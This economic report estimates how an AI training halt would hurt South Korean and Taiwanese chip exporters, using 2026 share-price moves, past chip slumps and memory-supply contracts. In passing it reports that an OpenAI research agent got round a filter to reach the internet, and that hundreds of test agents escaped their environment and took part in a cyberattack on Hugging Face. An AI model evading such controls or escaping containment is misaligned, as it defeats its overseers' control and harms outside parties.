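Much of the growth at risk may be temporary even without a halt. The Bank of Korea expects South Korea's economy to grow by an average of 3.7% a year in 2026–2028 but puts its potential growth, the pace it can sustain without pushing up inflation, at 2.4%. That is only 0.1 percentage points higher than in 2021–2025, according to The Korea Times' *BOK estimates S. Korea's potential growth rate at 2.4% for 2026-2028* (2026). On those figures, a halt would mostly hasten the end of a boom that South Korea could not have sustained for long.

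## How chip shares reacted to the pauses and warnings of 2026

Chip shares fell on two Mondays in September 2026, first after the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development and then after OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. They fell more on several other days that year, when investors were worried about interest rates, debt or Chinese competition. The September falls are therefore weak evidence of what a halt would cost, though slightly better evidence of which exporters investors expect to suffer most.

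### Two Mondays in September

In his essay published on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to International Business Times' *Nikkei 225 Slides 0.81% to Six-Week Low*.

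On 20 September, during a training run, one of OpenAI's research agents got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent requests to a public chatbot. An employee was investigating within 18 minutes, and OpenAI ended the run after two and a half hours. The company then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools, according to Stephan (2026), in *Aktien von SK hynix und Samsung unter Druck*. Any reaction in Asian markets came on Monday 28 September.

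| Fall in share price | 14 September | 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Samsung | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| TSMC | 1.2% | Market closed |
| ASML | 6.1% | – |
| Tokyo Electron | 1% | 0.4% |
| Advantest | Over 2% | 0.8% |

For 14 September, the Korean and Taiwanese figures come from 박, ASML's from Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijven noteren flink lager, AEX sluit met klein verlies* (2026), and the other two from Mint's *Japanese stocks*. For 28 September, the Korean falls come from Stephan and the Japanese ones from Gosenheimer's *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Uneinheitlich*. Some European chip shares lost 1 to 2% early that day, but ASML gained 4.2% the next day, according to wallstreet-online's *EuroStoxx im Plus*.

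### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of a piece of news from a share's usual movements. They estimate how the share would have moved without the news and subtract that from what it did:

Abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily drift, which is close to zero, and b is how strongly the share tends to move with the market. Both come from several months of earlier prices. As an invented example, suppose a share with a b of 1.5 falls by 6% on a day when the market falls by 1%. It would have fallen by 1.5% anyway, so the abnormal return is −4.5%. If the daily moves that the market doesn't explain have a standard deviation of 3%, a fall that large would happen by chance about one day in fifteen.

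It is hard to separate the reaction of chip shares from the wider market's move in South Korea, because SK Hynix and Samsung make up so much of the Kospi, the main Korean index, that their falls drag it down. The Kospi lost 3.3% on 14 September, and subtracting that from the chipmakers' falls would hide much of the reaction. TSMC has the same effect on Taiwan's index.

Japan offers a better comparison. The Topix, a broad index of Tokyo shares, rose by 0.74% on 14 September because bank shares gained from expected rate rises, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026). Amsterdam's main index barely moved, although it includes ASML. Investors were therefore selling AI shares in particular. Relative to these indices, ASML lost about 6% and Tokyo Electron a little under 2%. On 28 September, Tokyo Electron and the Topix both fell by 0.4%, so Tokyo Electron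 had no abnormal return that day.

The Nikkei, Tokyo's better-known index, fell by 0.8% on 14 September. Its volatility index, which is based on option prices, stood at 31.4 that day. Dividing that by the square root of 250, roughly the number of trading days in a year, gives an expected daily move of about 2%, so the fall was unremarkable.

### What else was moving prices

Investors had other reasons to sell on 14 September. Recent inflation figures had strengthened expectations that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week for the first time in more than three years (Mint's *US market crash* covers the American side of the sell-off). Oil was above $100 a barrel. Comparing AI shares with the broad market does not remove the effect of interest rates, because higher rates hurt AI shares more than most. Their prices depend on profits expected years ahead, and many of the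 companies building data centres rely on borrowed money.

Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. That mattered to chipmakers in its own right, because a share sale would have helped OpenAI pay for computing. SoftBank's shares fell by more than 10%; the Japanese investment company has a large stake in OpenAI.

Weekend trading gives a small clue to how much the two announcements mattered. Burgess and colleagues report that contracts tracking SK Hynix on Hyperliquid, a platform where people can bet on share prices around the clock, were down about 2.5% by Sunday afternoon in Singapore. That is less than half of Monday's fall, though few people trade there and the price may not have settled. Japanese chip shares were already falling before the essay appeared. Advantest lost 4.5% and Tokyo Electron 2.6% on Friday 11 September, more than either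 lost on Monday.

The second Monday is even harder to interpret. Oil rose again after Donald Trump rejected an Iranian proposal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Seoul's exchange had been closed for two days, so Korean prices were reacting to several days of news at once. In Tokyo it was the last day to qualify for many interim dividends, and the Nikkei had just risen for five days in a row. Finanzen.at's *Japanese Market Slightly Higher* (2026) shows Advantest and Disco up in early trading, and chip shares fell only later in the day. Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end lower after Nikkei's winning streak* (2026) blamed concern over rapid gains and did not mention OpenAI. Stephan concludes that the available reports are not enough to tell whether the incident caused the Korean falls or only coincided with them.

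Even a perfect measurement would leave a further problem, because neither event was a general halt. At most, each one made investors think a halt more likely:

Fall in share price = rise in the probability of a halt × loss of value if it happens

Suppose fear of a halt caused all of SK Hynix's 6.4% fall. If investors raised the probability of a halt by 10 percentage points, they expected one to destroy 64% of the company's value; a 40-point increase would imply an expected loss of 16%. Nobody measured the change in probability, so the expected loss can't be calculated from the share price alone.

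A rise of 40 points is hard to believe, since Trump had dismissed the warnings on the Sunday. A 64% loss of value is also hard to reconcile with the earlier middle estimate, in which the Korean companies' chip businesses lose 14% of one year's profit. Probably investors feared a much broader collapse in AI spending than a training-only halt would cause, and most of the fall also had other causes.

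OpenAI's pause was closer to a real halt, but only OpenAI paused, and it planned to resume once it had fixed its controls. The pause also stopped some inference, which a training-only halt would allow.

### How large an ordinary bad day was

| Date | SK Hynix | Samsung | What reporters blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | 15% | 10% | Doubts about the AI investment boom |
| 28 July | Up to 9.5% | Up to 9.5% | Nvidia's financing of OpenAI, Chinese competition |
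| 14 September | 6.4% | 4.1% | Amodei's essay |
| 28 September | 4.6% | 4.8% | OpenAI's pause, oil |
| 13 October | 8% | 10% | Bond yields and the cost of capital |

The fall on 13 July was a record for SK Hynix and helped trigger a trading halt across the Korean market. According to Semafor, TSMC reported a 36% jump in quarterly sales the same day. The figures for 28 July are intraday lows, not closing prices. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026) links that day's fall to reports that Nvidia might provide $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI project.

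Reporters' explanations for share moves are often imprecise. The Straits Times' *‘Brutal session’ for chip stocks shows AI trade is turning* attributes the falls in Asia on 13 October to rising bond yields, while wallstreet-online's *EuroStoxx gibt wieder nach* attributes ASML's fall of just over 4% that day to worries about Chinese AI. Both may be right, but such explanations call for caution, as do headlines that confidently attribute share moves to Amodei's essay.

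Equipment makers' shares also fell further on other days. Tokyo Electron fell by more than 4% on the morning of 22 October, after its American competitor Lam Research published a disappointing forecast (International Business Times' *Nikkei Sinks More Than 2% as Tokyo Electron Leads Chip Rout*). On 20 November, Dutch chip shares lost up to about 9% because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AEX-index krabbelt op, chipbedrijven herstellen na uitverkoop*.

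These comparisons are only partly reassuring for the exporters. Chip shares fell most on days when investors worried about who would pay for data centres, and a real halt could easily revive that worry.

Prices recovered quickly after the first Monday. Stephan and Kurschat (2026) report in *KI-Euphorie bekommt Dämpfer* that a week later, the popularity of Meta's AI assistant, Muse, had drawn investors back to AI shares. Even after losing 2.7% on 28 September, the Kospi was only 0.3% below its level before the essay. But no government had imposed a halt in the meantime, so investors had good reason to stop pricing one in.

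We can learn less from OpenAI's earlier pause. The company stopped some training for two weeks from late July, after hundreds of its test agents escaped their closed environment and took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It announced the pause on 18 August, according to Axios, so investors who sold chip shares at the end of July were probably not reacting to it. ASML and two other Dutch chip companies rose by up to 2.6% the day before the announcement (Nieuws.nl's *Koerswinsten chipbedrijven kunnen verlies AEX niet voorkomen*). The Straits Times describes the October falls as the heaviest since the end of July, so chip shares did not crash in mid-August, though they could have fallen by 4 or 5%.

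### What analysts made of it

Billy Leung thought a slower pace would help companies earn money from what they had already built, but Charu Chanana of Saxo saw a risk to share prices. She said valuations assumed "a relentless pace of technological progress" as well as strong demand, so even a possible delay could lead investors to sell, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*.

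Both views can be right, because a company's shares can fall while its sales hold up if investors had paid for faster growth than they now expect. Chanana herself thought projects already under way would probably protect suppliers of memory, networking and power equipment, but memory shares had some of the largest falls on the Monday.

Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote was more worried about debt. If AI development slowed, data-centre owners would still owe their lenders and landlords, whether or not customers used the computing. This is the most plausible way for a halt to do more damage than the loss of training orders alone, because lenders who lost money on one data centre would be slower to finance the next, even one meant for inference.

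Several of the calmer forecasters did not expect a slowdown. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their competitors pushed ahead. Bank of America compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down first, and called the controversy "noise" compared with the long-term trend in spending. Both arguments apply to voluntary restraint, because they rely on competition that a binding international halt would remove. The banks' confidence is therefore little evidence of how such a halt would affect chip orders.

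The investor Michael Burry dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. If he was right, chip demand would have weakened even without a halt.

Suppliers had reported no cuts in orders. SK Hynix issued no profit warning, and International Business Times' *SK Hynix ADRs Fall More Than 6% as Memory Rally Breaks* describes the sell-off as affecting the whole sector. The brokerage GF Securities, which 박 cites, found that wafers, advanced packaging, memory and circuit boards were still in short supply. South Korea's exports were still setting records in November. The September falls in share prices thus reflected a change in investors' expectations, which later orders did little to support.

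### Why memory fell further than TSMC

On 14 September, SK Hynix fell about five times as far as TSMC in their home markets, both of which had closed before trading began in Europe. The gap was narrower in New York, where both companies also have listed shares. Before the market opened there that day, SK Hynix was down 7.5% and TSMC 3.5%, according to 金融界. ASML was down 5.6%, Lam Research 8.2% and Nvidia 2.6%. Few people trade at that hour, but these five prices are easier to compare because they come from the same market at the same time.

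This order roughly matches the earlier estimates of losses from a halt, in which TSMC loses a smaller share of its sales than the memory or equipment makers. Tokyo Electron's shares fell 1% and Lam's about 8%, although the two companies sell similar machines to many of the same customers. The Tokyo market had closed hours before the heaviest American selling, so Japan's small falls don't show that its equipment makers are safer than their competitors.

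It is less clear that investors were thinking about training. Japan's Kioxia makes flash memory and no HBM, so it should suffer less than SK Hynix if data centres stop buying training chips. Yet its shares fell by 6.4% on 14 September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026), almost exactly as much as SK Hynix's, and by 4.4% two weeks later. SK Hynix depends more on HBM than Samsung does, but its shares fell further than Samsung's only on the first of the two Mondays.

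Investors seem to have sold memory companies as a group, probably because memory prices rise and fall sharply and the shares had already gained a lot. Shares in Micron, an American memory maker, had tripled during the year, even after October's falls. The ranking is reasonable evidence that any disappointment in AI spending, whether or not a training halt caused it, would hurt memory makers more than TSMC.

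## What earlier chip downturns did to exporting economies

World chip sales have slumped four times since 2000. South Korea's economy grew through all four slumps, while Taiwan's shrank in two, the dot-com crash of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008–09. These slumps show how the two economies and their governments respond when chip orders or prices collapse, though none of them began with a ban.

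| | 2001 | 2008–09 | 2018–19 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | −32% | −11% | −12% | −8% |
| South Korea's chip exports | −45% | −20% | −26% | −24% |
| Taiwan's goods exports | −17% | −17% | −1% | −10% |
| South Korea's economic growth | 3.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Taiwan's economic growth | −1.9% | −1.9% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| ASML's sales | −40% | −58% | +8% | +30% |
| Months until world chip sales passed their old peak | 48 | 36 | 36 | 24 |

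Changes are measured from the peak year for world sales to the lowest year, so the second column compares 2009 with 2007. Growth figures are for the lowest year, as first published. Statisticians later raised South Korea's 2001 figure to nearly 5%. Taiwan's export row covers all goods, not only chips.

The world figures come from releases by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, such as *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024). South Korea's 2019 figure comes from CGTN's *S. Korea exports see double-digit fall for 1st time in 10 years* (2020). Its 2023 figure is the change from the $129.2 billion that KPMG (2023) gives for 2022 to the $98.6 billion for 2023 implied by The Korea Times' *Korea's exports rise 8.2% in 2024 to new annual record* (2025).

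The last row compares full years, and monthly figures can make the recovery look shorter. AFP's *First drop in semiconductor sales since 2001* (2009) reports world sales of $22.3 billion in December 2007, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010) reports $22.4 billion in December 2009. By that measure, sales recovered in 24 months instead of 36.

In past downturns, South Korea's chip exports fell 1.4 to 2.9 times as much as world sales, mainly because the country sells so much memory. The earlier middle estimate for a training-only halt, a loss of 11% of Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory sales, therefore looks somewhat low. In 2001 and 2009, though, people were also buying fewer phones and PCs, which a halt would not cause. Past slumps still give some reason to favor a loss of 20 to 25%, between the middle and high estimates.

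ASML's sales fell heavily in the first two slumps and rose in the last two, which mainly affected memory chips. In 2019, sales of chipmaking equipment to South Korea fell 44% while those to Taiwan rose 68%, according to the industry association SEMI (2020). Chipmakers' spending helped Taiwan's total investment grow 9.1% that year, according to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. A training halt would hit the makers of processors and memory at the same time, so the 2001 slump is a better guide for ASML than the 2023 one.

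### The crash of 2001

In the late 1990s, phone and internet companies bought equipment for growth that did not happen. Chip sales rose by 37% to $204 billion in 2000, according to CIOL's *Chip sales continue four-month slide* (2001), and then fell to $139 billion. At the low point, in September 2001, sales were 44.6% below those of a year before, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sales in worldwide semiconductor markets expected to grow in fourth quarter* (2001).

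The industry badly underestimated the fall. South Korea's chip association first forecast that exports would rise by 9.6% in 2001. In July it predicted a fall of 20%, and by September a fall of 31 to 35%, according to The Register's *Korean chip exports fell 62% in August* (2001). The actual fall was about 45%, from $26 billion to $14 billion. (The second figure is implied by Wang and Sauve, in *South Korea*, who put DRAM exports at $4.4 billion, or 31% of all chip exports.)

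Taiwan had its first annual recession on record in 2001. The next table shows how much each kind of spending added to or subtracted from growth that year and in the milder slump of 2023. The figures come from Taiwan's central bank, which published its *Annual Report 2001* as the Central Bank of China and its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) as the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan).

| Contribution to Taiwan's growth, percentage points | 2001 | 2023 |
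|---|---|---|
| Exports | −4.6 | −3.0 |
| Imports (a fall adds to growth) | +6.9 | +3.3 |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| Household spending | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| Government consumption | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Change in inventories | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Growth** | **−1.9** | **+1.3** |

In both years imports fell by more than exports, so net trade added to growth. Taiwan's exporters import many of their parts and most of their machines, and they cut back on both when orders fall. Sales of chipmaking equipment to Taiwan fell from $9.3 billion to $3.2 billion in 2001, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002).

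Taiwan's economy shrank in 2001 mostly because private investment fell by 26.7%. Chips were only part of the reason for that fall, since Taiwan also had too many buildings and its manufacturers were moving production abroad. Even so, the table suggests that how much TSMC keeps building after a halt could matter as much to Taiwan's growth as the chip sales it loses. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 equals about 6% of Taiwan's GDP, although the company spends some of it abroad and much of it on imported machines.

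South Korea's economy kept growing even though the country lost a large share of its chip exports. Chips made up only about 15% of its exports (Kim and Song, *Prospects for Korea's Semiconductor Industry in 2001*, 2001). According to Hyundai Research Institute (2002), household spending rose by 4.2% and construction by 5.8%, while companies cut their investment in equipment by 9.8%. The OECD (2003) attributes the quick recovery to plentiful bank lending and supportive government policy. Some of that lending was on credit cards and led to a wave of defaults in 2003.

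### The memory glut of 2022–23

Customers stocked up on chips during the pandemic and spent much of 2023 using them up. South Korea's chip output in February 2023 was 41.8% lower than a year earlier, almost as steep a fall as in July 2001, according to Daum News' *Korea's chip collapse as bad as in 2008 and 2001*. The contract price of a common PC memory chip fell 18% in January and another 20% in April, to $1.45, according to The Asia Business Daily (2023).

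Samsung's chip division lost 4.6 trillion won in the first quarter of 2023, its first quarterly loss since 2009, and nearly 15 trillion won ($11.3 billion) over the year. The whole company's operating profit fell by 85%, according to Daum News' *Samsung's 2023 profit drops 85 percent, bleeding $11B from chip business* (2024). SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won.

The makers ended the glut largely by producing less. SK Hynix and Micron cut output first, while Samsung held out until April 2023, when its losses were already very large. By September the Korean trade ministry credited these cuts and demand for memory in AI servers for an improvement in exports, according to KED Global's *Korean Sept export drop eases as chip sales hit 1-year high* (2023). Chip exports grew in November for the first time in 16 months (monthly figures in VnExpress' *South Korea Dec exports up for third month but at slower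 pace* (2024)).

South Korea's car exports rose from $54.1 billion to $70.9 billion in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Exports Positive for 3 Consecutive Months* (2024). This increase made up for a little over half of the fall in chip exports.

Taiwan's economy was 3.5% smaller in the first quarter of 2023 than a year before, because exports were weak and the big technology firms were postponing investment. It still grew over the full year because household spending added three percentage points more to growth than in 2001 (see table). The government had just lifted its last pandemic restrictions, and people went out to eat and travelled abroad. The government also sent everyone NT$6,000 (about $190), or roughly 0.6% of GDP in total. A halt is unlikely to coincide with the end of another pandemic, so 2023 probably makes Taiwan look more resilient than it is.

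Demand for AI also helped end the slump. Taiwan's exports of electronic components fell by 10.7% in 2023, but its exports of computers, communications and audio-visual equipment, which include AI servers, rose by 28.9%, according to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site. In December they were almost double their level a year earlier. Some of the orders that helped both countries recover were therefore for training chips, and a halt would take those orders away.

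### Two rescues

Hynix, now SK Hynix, nearly failed in 2001. It had taken on heavy debts when the government pushed it to merge with LG's chip business, and it lost about 5 trillion won that year. The state-owned Korea Development Bank took over 80% of the bonds that Hynix had to repay. In October 2001 Hynix's creditors exchanged about 3 trillion won of debt for a claim on shares and lent it more money. The state had owned several of those creditors since the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

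In April 2002, Micron offered about $3.4 billion of its own shares for Hynix's memory business. Hynix's creditors were willing to sell, but its board refused. At the end of the year, the creditors converted almost 2 trillion won more of debt into Hynix shares.

Micron complained that the banks had acted on Seoul's orders and that the rescue was therefore a subsidy. In 2003 the United States imposed a 44% duty on Hynix's DRAM, and the European Union imposed one of 35%. Japan added a 27% duty in 2006, after Micron's Japanese subsidiary and Elpida, Japan's only remaining DRAM maker, asked for protection. South Korea challenged all three duties at the World Trade Organization. It won against the United States in 2005, but the appeal judges reversed the ruling a few months later. Hynix avoided some of the American duty by supplying customers from its factory in Oregon, and all three duties had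 ended by 2009.

By then Elpida needed help itself. In June 2009 the Japanese government approved a rescue in which the state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought ¥30 billion of Elpida's shares. The government promised to cover most of any loss, and banks lent the company about ¥100 billion more. Memory prices recovered in 2010 and then fell again, and in February 2012 Elpida filed for bankruptcy with debts of ¥448 billion. Micron bought it the following year.

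Hynix and Elpida made the same product in the same market, but only Hynix survived. Hynix's creditors removed much of its debt, while Elpida received mostly new loans and only a little new capital. The state put in ¥30 billion, about a fifteenth of what Elpida owed when it failed. The won and the yen also moved in opposite directions.

### How exchange rates and budgets absorb the loss

Chipmakers sell in dollars but pay their staff in won, yen or Taiwan dollars. When the home currency falls, each dollar of sales covers more of those wages. A dollar bought about 930 won on average in 2007 and about 1,280 in 2009. If the price of a chip fell from $10 to $7 over those two years, its price in won fell only 4%, from 9,300 to 8,960. South Korea's chip exports fell 20% in dollars over the period but rose about 10% in won.

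The rising yen hurt Elpida, a Japanese memory chipmaker. A dollar bought about ¥94 in 2009 but only ¥80 in 2011, so a chip that still sold for $10 brought in 15% less in yen.

A weaker currency shifts part of the loss from the chipmakers to everyone who buys imports, including households that pay more for fuel and food. It gives chipmakers no relief on costs they pay in foreign currency, such as ASML's machines. The won's fall in 2008 was also partly a separate crisis, in which foreign lenders withdrew their money and the US Federal Reserve had to supply South Korea with dollars.

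South Korea is much safer from a dollar shortage now. Even in the 2019 slump, its current-account surplus was $60 billion, a seven-year low, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Due to Semiconductors... Last Year's Current Account Balance Hits 7-Year Low* (2020). The Bank of Korea expects a surplus nine times as large in 2027. A halt would probably weaken the won, which would help Samsung and SK Hynix but add to inflation just as the Bank wanted to cut interest rates.

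Governments have mostly used their budgets to support other parts of the economy while chipmakers waited for prices to recover. Taiwan's state-owned companies invested 6% more in 2001 under a stimulus package, and the central bank cut interest rates aggressively, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange. But the government cut its own consumption by 2% because its finances were weak, and this worked against the stimulus. In 2019, higher public spending helped South Korea's economy grow by 2.0%, according to AMRO (2020), an organisation that monitors East Asian economies.

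A chip slump also reduces the taxes that pay for such help. In 2023 South Korea collected about 56 trillion won less tax than it had budgeted, partly because chipmakers' profits had vanished and partly because property sales were weak. The earlier middle estimate of the tax South Korea would lose from a halt is 27 trillion won, about half that shortfall.

The Korea Development Institute estimated in 2023 that a 10% fall in the volume of chip exports would reduce South Korea's GDP by 0.78%, while a 20% fall in their price would reduce it by only 0.15%, according to The Asia Business Daily. The production cuts that raised memory prices in 2023 therefore helped Samsung and SK Hynix but hurt measured growth.

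### Where the comparison fails

Chips made up 18.9% of South Korea's exports in 2022, according to KPMG, and more than half in late 2026. The 24% fall in chip exports in 2023 cut the country's total exports by about 4.5%. The same percentage fall today would cut them by over 12%, or about $180 billion a year. No other industry could make up for that loss, which is two and a half times what South Korea earned from all its car exports in 2023.

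Chipmakers, however, are now far richer. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung's chip division earned enough in less than two weeks to cover its entire loss for 2023. TSMC also has large cash reserves. A halt would have to be much worse than any of these four slumps before one of the large companies needed a rescue like Hynix's, but a server assembler or a small equipment maker might need one in a milder halt. If Seoul did support its memory makers, Micron would have the same reason to complain as in 2002, because the glut would hurt it too.

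A halt could cut chip orders faster than past slumps did. In 2001, thousands of makers of PCs, phones and network equipment reduced their orders over many months. Today a handful of cloud companies place most AI chip orders, and a halt would give them all the same reason to stop on the same day. Orders could also return quickly because there are so few buyers.

A halt would differ from earlier chip downturns most in how it ends. Downturns have lasted about 12 months on average and upturns about 39, according to figures from UNIST, a South Korean university. Downturns end because customers buy more when prices are low and chipmakers stop building factories. The markets for inference chips, ordinary memory and phones would still recover this way after a halt, but orders for chips to do the banned training would return only if governments lifted the ban, however low prices fell.

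## How long the halt lasts: contracts, lifting conditions and idle factories

A six-month halt with a fixed end would cost the exporters very little. A halt with no end date would cost them much more, partly because chipmakers would not know which kind of factory to build.

### Three halts compared

In the middle case of the order calculation, chip purchases fall 39% below plan in the first year, partly because buyers can use old training chips for inference. How much of that fall would happen, and whether suppliers would recover the lost sales later, depends on how long the halt lasts.

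Suppose governments banned large training runs from January to June 2027. In July, laboratories would want their old chips back, along with the new ones they had planned to add. Chips take several months to make, and a buyer who cancelled an order would lose its place in the queue, so most buyers would probably keep their orders. The loss in sales could then be close to zero. If laboratories instead delayed all their training plans by six months, the same calculation gives a one-time 14% fall in purchases for the year.

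In a three-year halt, purchases would be 39% below plan in the first year and 23% below in the next two. By the end, inference would be using all the old training chips. If laboratories then rebuilt to the size they had originally intended, they would have to replace those chips as well as buy what they had planned for that year, and orders would jump to 16% above plan. Chipmakers that had stopped expanding could not meet that demand, and prices would probably rise steeply.

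If the halt had no end date, exporters would have no rebound to plan for. Orders would stay at least 23% below plan. If inference grew more slowly as the models aged, orders could be less than half the planned level.

| | Six months, fixed end | Three years, with reviews | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | 0–14% below plan, once | 39% below, then 23% below, then 16% above | 39% below, then 23% or more below |
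| Memory prices | Small dip | Early fall, steep rise after lifting | Fall until makers cut output or stop expanding |
| Factory building | Continues | Buildings go up, machines wait | Companies postpone or redesign plants |
| Staff | Companies keep them | Engineers stay, builders leave | Hiring stops, packaging jobs go |

The first row is calculated, and the others are judgements. At their present profits, the memory makers could easily afford to keep their engineers for three years. Construction workers would be harder to get back. Micron already lists a shortage of skilled tradespeople among the reasons new memory factories take so long to build, and workers who had left for other projects would not be available when a review lifted the ban.

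### When governments would lift it

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has no end date. It would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They suggest these conditions for lifting it:

- researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend);
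- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to develop the technology.

World leaders could add other conditions for lifting the halt, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues consider a five-year pause but warn that it might not be long enough.

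None of these conditions has a date or a test that a chipmaker could track. Expert agreement is especially hard to forecast, since a few prominent dissenters could delay it for years. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 also depended on a condition, but OpenAI could decide for itself when that condition was met.

A halt could also end without anyone meeting the conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might abandon the agreement if they feared that a rival was secretly building superintelligence. Chip orders would then surge without warning.

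A review could also tighten the ban. Barnett argues that governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months, so a halt that began with only training would probably not stay that narrow for three years. Chipmakers would have to consider that the next review might restrict their products.

### Why an uncertain end can be worse than a long halt

A chipmaker cannot recover the money it spends on a factory nobody needs, so it has a reason to delay building until it knows more. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open the option value of waiting.

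Suppose a memory maker can build one of two plants, each costing $10 billion. One is equipped for HBM and the other for ordinary memory. A review in a year's time has a 50% chance of lifting the ban. The table gives the invented profit or loss on each plant after its cost:

| Billions of dollars | Ban lifted | Ban stays |
|---|---|---|
| HBM plant | +8 | −4 |
| Ordinary-memory plant | +1 | +1 |

Building the HBM plant now earns $2 billion on average, and building the ordinary plant now earns $1 billion. If the company waits for the review, it can build whichever plant suits the result, earning $8 billion from the HBM plant or $1 billion from the ordinary one. Waiting therefore earns $4.5 billion on average, or $4.1 billion in today's money if a year's delay costs 10%. That is more than either plant would earn if built now, so the company builds nothing this year.

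If the company knew the ban would stay, it would build the ordinary plant at once. Uncertainty about the halt therefore stops construction that would go ahead if the halt were known to be permanent, even though the company's prospects are better when the ban might be lifted. With these numbers, it would immediately build the HBM plant only if the chance of the ban being lifted were above 87%, and the ordinary plant only if that chance were below about 1.5%.

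Real companies would have more reason to hurry than the one in the example, because a competitor might build first and take their customers. Even so, waiting would still be the better choice in the example if it cost the company a quarter of its gain. The case for waiting would also be weaker if the plant could switch cheaply between HBM and ordinary memory.

Construction times change the comparison too. In July, Wallstreetcn quoted Samsung's memory sales chief, Kim Jae-june, as saying that a new plant takes more than three years to start production. If everyone expected a halt beginning in January 2027 to last exactly three years, Samsung would have little reason to delay a plant due to start construction that month, because it would not open until training had resumed. If the halt lasted just as long but was reviewed every year, Samsung would have a reason to delay each year.

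Chipmakers can keep some options open by putting up the building first, as Samsung and SK Hynix plan to do. More than half of the increase in Micron's capital spending in its 2027 financial year will go on construction, and the company says it will adjust its supply plans to the market.

### What the long-term agreements cover

Memory makers have signed multi-year contracts to protect themselves against a slump. Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. It is American, but its contracts are the best available guide to those of its Korean competitors.

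| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or contracts | 10 large customers signed, 10 negotiating | About 10 customers signed | 16 contracts signed by June |
| Coverage | Aims for 60–70% of capacity through 2030 | Over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028 | 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND volume in June |
| Money in advance | Large prepayments | – | $32 billion promised |
| Price | – | Within an agreed range | Ceiling and floor in the largest contracts |

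Samsung's customer numbers come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors*, and SK Hynix's come from 박. Samsung's 60–70% figure is a target, which Kim called "increasingly achievable" in October. Samsung's prospective customers include phone and car companies, whose needs would change little in a halt.

The Micron contracts are take-or-pay, so a customer must pay for the agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery. The seven contracts with large and medium-sized customers generally run to the end of 2030, and the nine with automotive companies generally last three years, according to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). In the largest, the price of existing products cannot rise above its level in spring 2026 or fall below a fixed floor.

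In June, S&P Global (2026) put the minimum revenue Micron could legally enforce at $100 billion. It put customers' financial commitments at about $22 billion, with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay). By the end of September, the minimum had risen to about $150 billion and the commitments to $32 billion (Rooprai, *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*).

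The guaranteed minimum of $150 billion comes to about $35 billion a year through the end of 2030. Micron expected to sell $61.5 billion of memory in the quarter to November 2026, so the minimum is about 14% of its annual sales at that rate. That would help Micron survive a collapse in demand but would not keep its sales at their current level.

The price floor is probably also quite low. At the prices of March to May 2026, the volumes in the June contracts would have brought in about $170 billion by the end of 2030, even without growth. The contracts' minimum was $100 billion, which suggests a floor about 40% below those prices. This estimate is rough, because the minimum also assumes the smallest volumes allowed, but it fits Micron's claim that its profit margin at the floor would exceed any past cycle's peak. A 40% price cut would still leave a gross margin of about 75%.

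If Korean contracts have similar floors, the price falls of 10% and 30% in the middle and high estimates for the memory makers would be too small to reach them. The ceiling might help sellers more, because they would at first lose nothing on contracts with customers who already pay less than the market price. Those customers would keep paying the same until the market price fell below the ceiling.

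The middle estimate for Samsung and SK Hynix included $67 billion lost to lower prices. If contracts fixed the price of half the memory, the loss would be about $33 billion. But customers with too much contracted memory would stop buying outside their contracts or resell the excess. Uncontracted prices would then fall by more than 10%, so the contracts would save the companies less than half of the $67 billion.

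### Whether customers could get out

Fortune (2026) reports that Micron's customers lose their deposits if they walk away, while Micron says it will return the deposits during the second half of the contract term. Both can be true if only customers who keep buying get refunds. The $32 billion in deposits equals about a fifth of the contracts' minimum revenue, so a customer who left would forfeit that fifth and Micron would have to claim the rest, in court if necessary. The deposits would protect Micron best in a halt that began soon, because Micron will have returned most of the money by 2030. A halt with no end date would outlast the contracts.

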